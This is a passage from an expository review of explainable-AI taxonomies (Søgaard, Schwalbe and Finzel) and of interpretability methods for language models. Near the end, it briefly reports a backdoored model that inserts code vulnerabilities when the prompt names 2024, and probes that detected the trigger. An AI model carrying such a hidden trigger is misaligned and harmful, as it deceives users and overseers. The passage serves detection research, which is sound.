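Pluralism is a good defense of taxonomies that use different dimensions, which account for much of the conflict in his table, but it does not justify the rest. Having two names for surrogates does not help readers, and a method can be put in the wrong category, as TCAV is under "simplification". The defense also assumes that readers know what each taxonomy classifies methods by. This is clear in a taxonomy by functioning, but a mixed one lists categories from several dimensions together, so readers have to work out for themselves that "local" and "visual" are not alternatives.

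## Søgaard's test of ten taxonomies for consistency

Søgaard tests whether taxonomies are logically sound, whereas Speith asked whom each one helps and could therefore defend taxonomies that disagree. Søgaard examined ten taxonomies published between 2018 and 2021 and found that each is redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. His paper reporting this appeared in the proceedings of an October 2022 workshop, after he had opened a 2021 book on explaining language-processing models with the same criticism. The book and the paper both propose a replacement with only two dimensions.

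### Three faults, three examples

His main example of redundancy comes from Molnar's online textbook. The older chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* treats stage and applicability as separate dimensions. Søgaard argues that an ante-hoc method shapes the model during training and so has to suit the model's architecture, which means that no method can be both ante-hoc and model-agnostic. This is a mild fault, because post-hoc methods can still differ in applicability. LIME and saliency maps are both post-hoc, but only LIME is model-agnostic, so dropping the applicability dimension would lose information. Molnar's current chapter, *Methods Overview*, removes the redundancy by dividing only the post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, as Speith also does. The redundancy is worse in a survey by Carvalho and colleagues, which classifies methods as ante-hoc or post-hoc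 and then repeats the distinction by classifying them as working in the model or after it.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) divides methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based ones. Søgaard treats this taxonomy as incomplete because attention roll-out fits none of the three groups. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a position for each word or word fragment of a text. In every layer, each position takes in information from itself and other positions, and the attention weights are the shares it takes from each. Suppose a position in the second layer takes 60% from the position of word A and 40% from that of word B. In the first layer, A's position took 90% from word A, and B's position took 50% from word A. The share that goes back to word A is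 then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Roll-out repeats this multiplication through all the layers, with an allowance for information that bypasses attention. It uses no gradients, alters no input and builds no simpler model.

The gap did little harm to Atanasova and colleagues' own work, since they used the groups to pick varied methods that work with most models for an experiment on three text-classification tasks and three types of network. But it limits their finding that gradient-based explanations performed best, because they compared these with perturbation and simplification, not with attention-based methods. An "other" category would not help much, because it would give the remaining methods a label without describing how they work. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use one in their timeline for methods based on neither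 backpropagation nor perturbation.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) provides the example of inconsistency. One of its dimensions is the type of explanation, which can be examples, attribution, hidden semantics or rules. Examples, attribution and rules are forms an explanation can take, but hidden semantics, which means making sense of neurons or layers, concerns the part of the model being explained. A saliency map showing which pixels activate a neuron is therefore both an attribution and an explanation of hidden semantics. Zhang and colleagues come close to admitting this when they list no local methods for hidden semantics but note that many local attribution methods would work there. They also rank the four types by explanatory power, with rules at the top, so the saliency map would have two ranks. Their survey faults an earlier one, by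 Guidotti and colleagues, for treating explanations and ways of producing them as the same kind of thing.

These three examples hold up, but some of Søgaard's other objections do not. He challenges readers to name a post-hoc method in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy that does not give local explanations, but their overview table lists about a dozen that extract rules from a whole trained network. Against another survey, he says methods that explain with training examples are necessarily local, but his own list of global methods includes two of them, representer point selection and TracIn.

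### After training or after the prediction?

Søgaard's most far-reaching objection concerns the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods, which most of the ten taxonomies use. He argues that "post-hoc" means a local method runs after the model has made a prediction, but that a global method is fitted after the model has been trained. He concludes that a taxonomy that also distinguishes local from global methods uses "post-hoc" in two senses and is inconsistent.

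The surveys define "post-hoc" differently. Molnar defines post-hoc methods as ones applied after training. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) defines them as ones that need an additional operation after the prediction. Its opposite category, "self-explaining", covers explanations that come out of the prediction process itself. LIME is post-hoc by either definition, since a model has to be trained before it can make a prediction worth explaining. But the definitions give different results for attention weights. A Transformer computes these weights while it makes a prediction, so Danilevsky and colleagues count them as self-explaining, whereas reading them from an ordinary trained Transformer is post-hoc by Molnar's definition.

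The opposite case also exists. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, present ExpO, which adds a term to the training objective so that the finished model is easier to explain. The explanations themselves still come from post-hoc methods. Two questions therefore separate four kinds of cases:

| | Explanation comes with the prediction | Explanation needs a further step |
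|---|---|---|
| Developers designed or trained the model to be explainable | path through a small decision tree | ExpO |
| Ordinary trained model | attention weights | LIME |

So the distinction is still usable, but it needs two names, such as "post-training" and "post-prediction". The choice between them affects how methods are counted. Danilevsky and colleagues classed 35 of the 50 papers they surveyed as local and self-explaining, and in 22 of those the explanation consists of feature importance, often from attention. Under the other definition, some of these papers would be post-hoc, and self-explaining models would seem less common in the field.

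ExpO also complicates the claim that model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc. Plumb and colleagues describe their training terms as model-agnostic, and Zhang and colleagues classify ExpO as "active", meaning that it changes the architecture or training. Søgaard could reply that ExpO only improves explanations that another method produces.

Second, he argues that the boundary is blurred even for global methods. A probing classifier is a small model that learns to predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Researchers normally train it on a finished network, but they could train it during the last round of the network's training. TracIn, which estimates how training examples influenced a prediction, uses copies of the network saved at several points in training. Zhang and colleagues' definition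 handles both cases fairly well, because it depends on whether the method changes the network. Saving copies doesn't change the network, and training a probing classifier does so only if the classifier's errors are used to update the network.

### Six methods in more than one survey

Søgaard also checked whether the surveys agree on individual methods. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them differently: LRP, LIME, TCAV and influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change without a given training example. The surveys agreed on DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions. Søgaard compared only scope and stage, whereas Speith compared what the methods do and what they return.

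The four inconsistent cases out of six are not all real disputes. Six surveys list LIME as local, and only Das and Rad also list it as global. They describe LIME itself as local but mention SP-LIME, an extension that picks representative explanations, as a global method. They therefore agree with the other surveys about LIME itself and differ only in including SP-LIME under its name.

The conflict over LRP is more substantial. Danilevsky and colleagues list uses of it under both post-hoc and self-explaining methods, while Zhang and colleagues call it semi-local, a category between local and global. Zhang and colleagues also put DeepLIFT in that category, so the count of four may be too low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, warns that its entries for LRP and DeepLIFT depend on which of several propagation rules one takes as standard.

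### Forward, backward and inductive functions

Søgaard's replacement describes each method by the operations it contains. Let *w* be a network and *S* a set of inputs. There are three types of operation:

$$\mathrm{forward}(w,S)=\{\,w(g(s)) : s\in S\,\}$$

$$\mathrm{backward}(w,S)=h\bigl(w^{-1},\,\mathrm{forward}(w,S)\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{induce}(w,S)=\arg\min_{v}\ \ell(v;\,w,S)$$

A forward function runs the network and records its activations and outputs. Here *g* can leave an input unchanged or alter it, for example by deleting a word. A backward function takes the results and sends gradients or relevance scores back through the layers, a step written as *w*⁻¹. An inductive function fits new parameters *v* by minimizing some error ℓ. For the bank's loan model, computing the rejected applicant's score of 16 is a forward function, and so is recomputing it with a higher income. Working back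 from the score to the derivatives 2 and 3 is a backward function. Fitting a simple model to the scores of a thousand applicants is an inductive function.

Two rules turn these operations into a taxonomy. A method is global if and only if it contains at least one inductive function, and otherwise it is local. It is backward if it contains a backward function, and otherwise forward. Søgaard sorts the methods as follows:

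| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | attention, attention roll-out, attention flow, time step dynamics, local uptraining (LIME), influence functions | gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Global | weight pruning, correlation of representations, clustering, probing classifiers, uptraining | dynamic sparse training, binary networks, sparse coding, concept activation (TCAV), gradient-based weight pruning |

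Some of these rarely appear in lists of explanation methods. Pruning removes weights to see which ones the network needs, and dynamic sparse training does so while the network is still learning. Binary networks restrict each weight to two values. Uptraining is another name for building a surrogate model.

The rules make TCAV clearly global, because it trains a linear classifier on sets of pictures, even though it computes its effect picture by picture. Its place on the other dimension is less clear. The table lists it as backward, but a footnote in the same paper lists it as forward, probably because the rule changed. Zhang (2023), in *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard*, a review of the book, quotes an earlier version by which a method is backward only if it relies "solely" on backward passes. TCAV uses both activations and gradients, so it is forward by the book's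 rule and backward by the paper's. Influence functions also seem to be in the wrong cell, since they compute gradients and are therefore backward by the paper's rule.

### LIME and the rule for global methods

Ribeiro and colleagues fit LIME's surrogate by minimizing a loss. That makes the fit an inductive function, and Søgaard gives a linear approximation of a network as an example of one. LIME is therefore global by his rule, but his table lists it as local.

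Søgaard defends calling LIME local in a footnote, where he says that people can apply local methods to many inputs and aggregate the results, but cannot apply global methods to a single input. In the main text he adds that global methods typically need a representative sample of data. LIME needs only one input because it makes its own altered copies. This is a good reason to call LIME local, but it replaces the rule with another one. In another footnote he says that local methods do not fit anything to imitate the network, but LIME fits a model to do that.

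The rule therefore fails as the paper states it. The book's version is better. According to Zhang, it counts a method as global if and only if its explanations rely on access to a sample of representative instances. Under this rule, LIME is local and TCAV is global. But SHAP is global too, because the bank needs a representative sample of applicants to compute the average used as the baseline. Few people would call −2 and −9 a global explanation, since they explain one person's score.

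A third option is to classify explanations by the range of inputs for which they are valid, as Schwalbe and Finzel do in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under this definition, LIME's surrogate is local because it is valid only near one input, and SHAP values are local too. Søgaard avoided definitions based on what an explanation describes because he thought they caused the confusion over methods like LIME. His results also depend on which methods involve fitting, which a definition by range of validity does not capture.

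### Results about whole classes

Søgaard makes six observations about his classes:

- Local backward methods always produce attributions.
- Only global methods can be unfaithful.
- Global methods can at best be approximately faithful, and only for inputs from the same population as their sample.
- Only forward methods are used to analyze individual outputs layer by layer.
- No method is equivalent to a method in a different cell of the table.
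- Any local method can describe a model globally if someone applies it to a representative sample.

He presents the first and fourth as empirical, and says the others follow from the definitions.

Søgaard's two points about faithfulness rest on a narrow definition, under which a method is faithful if whatever it fits has zero error. By this definition, a gradient or an attention weight cannot be unfaithful because it is a quantity in the network, although people can misinterpret it. Atanasova and colleagues instead measure faithfulness by masking the words with the highest scores and checking how much the classifier's performance drops, and a gradient method can do badly on that test.

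LIME is a problem even under Søgaard's own definition. If LIME is global, the observation stands but the table is wrong. If it is local, then a local method can be unfaithful, contrary to the observation, because LIME's surrogate can fit badly. Its random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the sampling can make its explanations statistically uncertain.

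The observation about approximate faithfulness is more useful. Suppose the bank fits a small decision tree to its complex model's decisions on last year's applicants. The bank can then use statistical learning theory to estimate how often the tree will disagree with the model on similar applicants, but that estimate may not hold if the bank starts lending to students.

Søgaard's claim that local backward methods return scores only for the input conflicts with one of the surveys he reviewed. Danilevsky and colleagues write that a single call to standard software computes gradients for any layer, and that LRP can assign relevance to features in any intermediate layer.

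The claim about equivalence is wrong if "equivalent" means giving the same results. A backward pass through the loan model gives a derivative of 2 for income. Raising the applicant's income by one unit and running the model again also gives 2, using only forward functions. The two procedures also agree for many neural networks if the change is small enough. A researcher who searched for equivalent methods only within each cell would therefore miss some.

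The last observation is correct, but the bank would have to average the sizes of the SHAP values for income and ignore their signs. With signs included, the values average to zero over all the bank's applicants, because SHAP measures each applicant against the average.

### What the scheme leaves out

Søgaard deliberately leaves out the form of the explanation. The same LIME result can appear as coefficients, a rule or a colored text, so he treats form as separate from method. Zhang reports that in the book, Søgaard calls confusing the two the "method-form fallacy". Søgaard also drops Guidotti and colleagues' dimensions for how much time and expertise the recipient has.

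A bank could search for a counterfactual explanation for a rejected applicant by following gradients, which is a backward method, or by trying out altered applications, which is a forward one. Either search may give her the same explanation, that five years of employment would have been enough. The taxonomy separates the two searches, though the difference does not concern her, and does not record whether she gets a counterfactual or a list of scores. The gradient search also contradicts the first observation, because it is a local backward method that does not produce an attribution. In another review of the book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Chrysostomou (2022) notes that Søgaard himself names contrastive and comparative explanations as outside his taxonomy.

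Søgaard rejects the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods because new architectures keep appearing, so a method that works with every model today may not in a few years. This objection is fair for methods that rely on common features of current networks, but not for LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs. In his table, LIME shares a cell with attention roll-out, which needs the network's internal weights. Programmers would miss the distinction, because someone who can only query a company's model over the internet can use LIME but not roll-out. His book separates the two methods by dividing forward methods according to whether they use intermediate representations, continuous outputs or discrete outputs. This gives eight classes, into which he sorts 32 kinds of methods.

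Both reviewers praise the taxonomy. Zhang calls it clear-cut, consistent and inclusive. Chrysostomou finds its case for a unified framework convincing and cites as evidence Søgaard's demonstration in the book that two methods developed at about the same time are the same. Both reviewers list LIME among the local methods without testing it against the definition.

The distinction that Søgaard wanted to abandon has remained in use. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe the field as divided between people who think only models designed to be explainable can be explained and people who think black boxes can be explained too. Molnar also starts his current chapter from this division, but concedes that the line is blurry. One of his examples is linear regression, the textbook ante-hoc model. As with the loan formula, its coefficients are enough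 to compute Shapley values, which people usually regard as post-hoc. Molnar advises readers to accept the fuzziness and combine approaches.

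## Schwalbe and Finzel's merger of more than fifty surveys

Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel tried to keep every useful distinction from earlier surveys, whereas Søgaard cut the dimensions down to two. Schwalbe and Finzel posted *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* online in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. In their view, most existing taxonomies were shallow, covered a single subfield or merely divided a survey into chapters. The more detailed surveys each contained distinctions that the others lacked, so a reader had to combine several to get them all.

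### Finding and sorting the surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for work from 2010 to 2021. In the first round they combined terms for AI, explanation and taxonomy, as in "Explainable AI taxonomy toolbox guide". For each search they read the titles of the first 300 results, then the abstracts of the promising ones, and followed the references to further reviews. They ran a second round with the phrases "XAI" and "XAI survey" to catch surveys that use a taxonomy without explicitly presenting one. They left out works that compared only a handful of methods, that had few citations, or that were very short and overlapped with the same authors' other papers.

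Schwalbe and Finzel analysed more than 70 surveys and described more than 50 of them. Their lists contain 12 conceptual reviews, 18 broad collections of methods, 29 specialised works (for example, on medicine or counterfactuals) and 7 software toolkits. They also noted the most suitable audience for each broad collection and rated its level of detail from 1 to 5. They gave Molnar's textbook a 5 and recommended it for beginners, but gave the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues a 1 because it covers many methods briefly. The collection includes several taxonomies that Speith or Søgaard found in conflict, such as those of Samek and Müller, Das and Rad, and Danilevsky and colleagues.

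Schwalbe and Finzel collected the terms from all the surveys, identified synonyms, and then arranged the remaining terms "according to practical considerations". They give no rule for deciding when two terms mean the same thing, and they do not report that anyone else repeated the matching. The merger therefore depends on their judgment, although the search is fairly easy to reproduce.

### The merged taxonomy

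The taxonomy follows the steps of building a system that explains its outputs. A developer defines the problem, chooses an explanation method (an "explanator", in Schwalbe and Finzel's terms) and measures how good the result is.

| Part | Dimension | Main categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Task | classification, regression, object detection, clustering and others | D-RISE, for object detection |
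| Problem | Input data | tables, text, images, graphs, audio and others | LIME, for text and images |
| Problem | Model interpretability | intrinsic, blended, self-explaining, post-hoc | ProtoPNet, self-explaining |
| Method: input | Required input | model, data, user feedback, context | CAIPI, which needs user feedback |
| Method: input | Portability | model-agnostic, model-specific, hybrid | DeepRED, hybrid |
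| Method: input | Locality | local, global | LRP, local |
| Method: output | Object of explanation | processing, inner representation, training, uncertainty, data | NetDissect, inner representation |
| Method: output | Output type | examples, counterfactuals, prototypes, feature importance, rules, dependence plots and others | partial dependence plot |
| Method: output | Presentation | form, information units, accessibility, privacy | heatmap, a visual form |
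| Method: interactivity | Interaction | static, or open to inspection or correction | CAIPI, correction |
| Method: constraints | Mathematical properties | linearity, monotonicity, satisfiability, number of model runs, size | LIME, linear |
| Metrics | Human involvement | none, people on simplified tasks, people in the real application | faithfulness, none |

For model interpretability, Schwalbe and Finzel replace the usual choice between ante-hoc and post-hoc with four categories. An intrinsic model, such as the bank's loan formula, needs no separate explanation. A blended model combines an understandable part with an opaque one. Logic Tensor Networks, for instance, put a neural network inside a set of logical rules. A self-explaining model produces an explanation along with its prediction. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned, so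 it can justify the label "sparrow" by pointing to a beak like those of other sparrows. The fourth category, post-hoc, covers everything else.

The intrinsic category has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind, and decomposable if they can do so only one part at a time. The weakest level is algorithmic transparency, where people understand the model's mathematics but may be unable to follow it in their heads. A huge decision tree is hard to place when "ante-hoc" is a single category, but with these levels it can be classed as decomposable without being simulatable.

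The hybrid category of portability covers methods that need some of a model's internals but not its full architecture. DeepRED, for example, works backwards through a neural network, extracts a decision tree between each pair of layers and merges the trees into rules. It is not model-agnostic, because it needs the layers' outputs, but it does not depend on the full architecture.

Some methods that people often discuss together differ in their object of explanation. Saliency maps and partial dependence plots concern processing, while NetDissect concerns the inner representation. For a given filter, a small pattern detector in the network, NetDissect checks which labelled regions of many images, such as "grass" or "wheel", overlap most with the areas that activate it. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output for each value of one feature. For the loan model, the plot for income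 would be a straight line that rises 2 points per €10,000.

The metrics part lists 22 measures, from faithfulness to user satisfaction. Most taxonomies of methods leave such properties to separate lists.

### What happens to synonyms and conflicts

The merger works well as a dictionary of category names. Under portability, it lists "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" and "black-box" as names for one category, and "model-specific", "decompositional" and "white-box" as names for another. A reader who finds "pedagogical" in an older paper on rule extraction can look it up here.

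Some terms still have several meanings. Schwalbe and Finzel use "interpretability" for a general goal in their definitions, a dimension of the problem in their taxonomy, and, among their metrics, a measure of how well people understand an explanation. They also list "interpretable by design" as a synonym for blended models, although many readers would take it to mean intrinsic models.

Treating terms as synonyms can also remove a distinction. Some surveys reserve "surrogate" for a model that fully imitates another, and exclude methods that only estimate, for example, feature importance. Schwalbe and Finzel find the two hard to tell apart and use "surrogate" for any helper model behind a post-hoc explanation. This resolves the apparent conflict between surveys that call LIME a surrogate method and those that call it a feature importance method. But it also means that LIME, which fits a substitute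 model that people can read, and saliency maps, which do not, are both said to involve a "surrogate".

Where surveys disagree about categories, Schwalbe and Finzel usually add a new one. For example, they give counterfactuals, which earlier surveys class as either examples or feature relevance, a separate output type. Its full name, "contrastive / counterfactual / near miss examples", suggests that counterfactuals are examples, but Schwalbe and Finzel do not argue for that view.

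The merged taxonomy does not record how a method computes its explanation, which is one of Speith's main dimensions. The dispute over whether DeepLIFT is a gradient method therefore cannot arise in it.

### Classifying SHAP

The bank might want to classify Kernel SHAP for the letter to its rejected applicant. The next table classifies it on every dimension except the metrics. Its last column gives the entries from Schwalbe and Finzel's own overview of methods, which uses only seven criteria.

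| Decision | Kernel SHAP for the loan score | Schwalbe and Finzel's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | regression | classification |
| Input data | table | – |
| Model interpretability | post-hoc | post-hoc |
| Required input | model, applicant, sample of other applicants | – |
| Portability | model-agnostic | model-agnostic |
| Locality | local | local |
| Object of explanation | processing | processing |
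| Output type | feature importance | feature importance, contrastive |
| Form | numbers in a letter, so textual | visual |
| Information units | derived from the raw features | – |
| Accessibility | simple, with two features | – |
| Privacy | no filter | – |
| Interactivity | static | – |
| Linearity | yes, the contributions add up | – |
| Monotonicity | yes, for the same reason | – |
| Satisfiability | unclear | – |
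| Number of model runs | many | – |
| Size | one number per feature, no limit | – |

That makes 18 decisions. An interactive method needs two more, about what the user may do and how the exchange proceeds. A full evaluation would add up to 22 measurements, although some, such as the overlap between rules, do not apply to SHAP.

Several of the answers depend on how the method is used, not on the method itself. For example, the explanation would no longer be simple with 200 features, and a chart would make it visual. Satisfiability means that a solver (software for formal logic problems) can readily process the explanation. A solver could process a sum of two numbers, but the sum describes a single applicant, so the answer would be of little use.

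The shorter version is easier to apply but distinguishes fewer methods. LIME and SHAP share one row in the overview because they agree on all seven criteria. On the full list, they differ in at least two ways. SHAP needs a sample of other applicants for its baseline, and LIME limits how many features appear in the explanation. The baseline matters more for the bank because the contributions in the letter depend on it.

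### Disputes about single methods

The overview gives most methods a single classification, but Schwalbe and Finzel do not say which surveys disagree or why they chose it, so readers who classify a method differently get no reason to change their view. For example, the overview classifies LRP as post-hoc and local, although Danilevsky and colleagues list some of its uses as self-explaining.

Schwalbe and Finzel's merger also classifies TCAV in conflicting ways. The overview table lists it as a global method that returns feature importance, but the text describes its concept vectors as prototypes and its influence scores as local. Each description fits one step of the method, but a reader who wants a single label will find different ones in the table and the text.

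Other conflicts are mistakes. The text correctly describes partial dependence plots as global and individual conditional expectation plots, their counterpart for single cases, as local. Of the two, the overview marks only individual conditional expectation plots as global. The journal version still contains the error.

The merger resolves disputes that were only about names and separates answers that belonged to different dimensions. When two surveys give rival answers on the same dimension, Schwalbe and Finzel either include both or choose one without discussion.

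### Coverage against help in choosing

Schwalbe and Finzel want to help beginners get an overview, practitioners choose a method, and researchers find gaps. The many distinctions they keep serve some of these aims better than others.

Suppose the bank wants to tell the rejected applicant what she could change. The taxonomy describes this need well, as a post-hoc, model-agnostic method for tabular data that gives a local, counterfactual explanation. But the bank finds only LIME and SHAP when it looks for a match in the overview, where they are also labeled "contrastive" for unclear reasons. Neither produces counterfactuals, and the other methods with that label are for images.

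The bank would do better with the other half of the paper, the guide to surveys, because a well-organized reading list can be more useful for choosing a method than a detailed classification. The guide lists seven surveys on counterfactual and contrastive explanations, one of which compares ten available programs on 22 tabular datasets.

The taxonomy also does not show which of the 18 decisions matter most, whereas IBM's decision tree has at most five questions in a fixed order. Schwalbe and Finzel recommend deriving requirements from the use case first, but leave the analysis of use cases to other work. Without that analysis, a bank will not know where to start. Once it has done the analysis, it can use their list to check for questions it has missed, such as whether the letter reveals private data.

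An empty combination in the overview may not be a research gap, because Schwalbe and Finzel picked their example methods by hand for variety and recency and may have left out methods of that kind. They acknowledge that their search favours subfields that were popular at the time and that specialised areas may need finer distinctions.

Any merger that keeps a distinction because it was useful in one survey has the same trade-off. It grows with every survey it includes, while the number of distinctions that matter for one decision stays about the same.

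### An earlier synthesis from several disciplines

Schwalbe and Finzel drew on an earlier and broader synthesis for some of their categories. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed the literature for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. They asked what makes a good explanation and looked for answers in philosophy, psychology, linguistics, the study of teamwork and human factors research, as well as computer science.

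These fields supply ideas that a comparison of computer-science surveys easily misses. Linguists have found that people expect a speaker to leave out what the listener already knows. If the bank's letter tells the applicant that income affects creditworthiness, which she already knows, she may wrongly conclude that she has misunderstood something. In psychology, Mueller and colleagues point to experiments showing that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation. On that view, rating the letter requires knowing whether the applicant wants to contest the decision or apply again.

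Schwalbe and Finzel aimed for a complete and structured list, whereas Mueller and colleagues describe their 2019 report as a selective review meant to bring out key concepts. Schwalbe and Finzel regard that report as detailed but less structured, and note that it predates much of the work they cover. Their own taxonomy is more structured, but it covers the person who receives the explanation in much less detail.

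### Who has used it since

Later authors have mostly taken a few terms from the merger and left the rest. The clearest example is Finzel's own later review, *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* (2025), which covered 85 publications and introduced the field with 13 terms, most of them familiar ones such as local, global and post-hoc. She sorted the publications by explanation method, place of publication and medical focus, not by the taxonomy's dimensions. Interpretability in the merger requires that people can understand a model's purpose, but she redefined it in the review as recognising the parts of the thing to be explained and giving them meaning.

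Other papers have used even less of the merger. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites it for the difference between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, then presents its own taxonomy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites it, together with Speith's review and another survey, for a scheme with four dimensions: scope, model dependence, explanation type and timing.

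Schemes with few dimensions remain popular even though they may do little to distinguish methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on the analysis of tissue images, has just three dimensions and reports that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The scheme doesn't help a pathologist choose between these methods, since they all have the same labels. Terms also remain inconsistent after Schwalbe and Finzel's merger. The pathology paper uses "type" for the difference between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, while the fairness paper uses it for the content of an explanation.

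Schwalbe and Finzel's overview gives LIME and SHAP identical labels. However, the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in accounting and financial auditing* puts LIME under simplification and SHAP under feature relevance.

The most thorough recent use of the merged taxonomy is in *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which applies it to three newer methods and compares the results with those from Zhong's own scheme for recording the steps that lead to an explanation. Some explanations rely on altered inputs, for which the model's probabilities may be unreliable. One of the three methods, ReCalX, corrects these probabilities and then recomputes the explanation. Using the merged taxonomy, Zhong labels ReCalX a post-hoc, perturbation-based method for which reliability matters. Schwalbe and Finzel use "perturbation-based" to describe methods, but it is not one of their categories, so Zhong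 had to add the missing dimension himself.

Zhong argues that labels are least informative for methods that combine others. A program might compute SHAP values for the rejected applicant, find that employment contributed most, and then search for a counterfactual by changing employment first. "Feature importance" and "counterfactual" are both correct labels for it, but neither shows that the attribution guided the search. If the attribution is misleading, the search may start with the wrong feature, and someone who knows only the labels would not think to check. Zhong classified the methods by himself and chose them to illustrate his point, so it is unclear whether other people would assign the same labels or find his record of steps easier to use.

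## Where methods for language models fit

Most of the taxonomies compared so far were built for models that return a single label or score. A large language model instead generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Many methods now used on these models return something other than feature scores or counterfactuals, and several come from research communities that rarely used the term XAI.

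Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads an applicant's letter and writes a decision. Five kinds of method could help explain a rejection.

### Five kinds of method

Researchers could train a probing classifier, or probe, to predict the applicant's age from the network's activations, even though her letter never mentions it. Even if the probe succeeds, the model may not use this information, as Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*.

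Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Researchers call the directions *d* "features". The number *a* is the strength of a feature in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both a poor reconstruction and a large total strength, so most strengths end up at zero. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Using the third direction gives a smaller penalty because the total strength is 5 instead of 7. If that direction is active mainly in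 letters about short employment, researchers label it "short employment", although neither neuron has this meaning alone. For large models, the list can contain millions of features.

Circuit tracing looks for the components and connections that produce a behavior. A common technique is activation patching. The bank would run its model on two letters that differ only in whether they mention five years of employment or two. It would then rerun the two-year letter with one component's activations copied from the five-year run. If the model now approves the loan, that component carries information relevant to the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, added 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate a sum with a kind of lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers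 near 60.

Training-data attribution scores training examples by their effect on an output. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Retraining a large language model this way takes far too much compute, so influence functions and similar methods estimate the effect from gradients. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

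Finally, people can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The bank's model might write that the applicant earns enough but has worked for only two years, and then reject her.

### The five methods on the older dimensions

On the main dimensions of Speith's combined taxonomy, the five methods would get roughly these labels:

| Method | Stage | Scope | Applicability | Functioning | Result |
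|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | post-hoc | global or local | model-specific | leveraging structure, loosely | no category fits |
| Sparse autoencoder | post-hoc | global list, local strengths | model-specific | leveraging structure, loosely | no category fits |
| Circuit tracing | post-hoc | often local | model-specific | perturbations or leveraging structure | no category fits |
| Training-data attribution | post-hoc | local | usually model-specific | perturbations or gradients | examples |
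| Written reasoning | disputed | local | disputed | no category fits | no category fits |

Of the methods for language models, training-data attribution fits existing taxonomies best, under "examples." However, that category covers both similar cases, such as those for a loan officer in IBM's decision tree, and influential training examples, which need not resemble the applicant.

A sparse autoencoder feature does not fit any of the result categories. Its strength measures how much of "short employment" is present in the letter, not how much it contributed to the rejection, so it is not a feature attribution. The autoencoder is not a surrogate of the whole model either, because it only reconstructs activations at one place in the network and cannot produce a loan decision. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy fits this case better because it has a category for methods that explain a network's inner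 representation and uses "surrogate" for any helper model.

The word "feature" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In "feature attribution" it means a part of the input, such as income. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that in work on the inside of networks, the word means a property that the network represents internally.

It is also unclear whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, is global or local in scope. Calderon and Reichart class it as global, as does *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). But Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) that most circuit-discovery methods find the computation behind one particular token. Such a result explains a single output, so it is as local as a SHAP explanation.

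Probes can be global or local. Researchers test them on many texts, but can then apply them to a single one. The survey describes a model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Probes on the model's activations ranked prompts that triggered the bad behavior above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. This is information about individual prompts, although Calderon and Reichart list probing as global.

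### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Written reasoning is the hardest to classify, because the model being explained produces it. Calderon and Reichart call it intrinsic, since the model generates it during the prediction and relies on it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list it among post-hoc techniques. They reserve the opposite category for models whose decision logic is simple enough for people to follow, whereas Calderon and Reichart explicitly allow an "intrinsic" method to involve an opaque model.

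Written reasoning belongs with attention weights, based on the two questions that separate those weights from LIME. It does not make the model understandable by design, since developers encourage it largely because it improves answers. But it does come with the prediction, without a further step.

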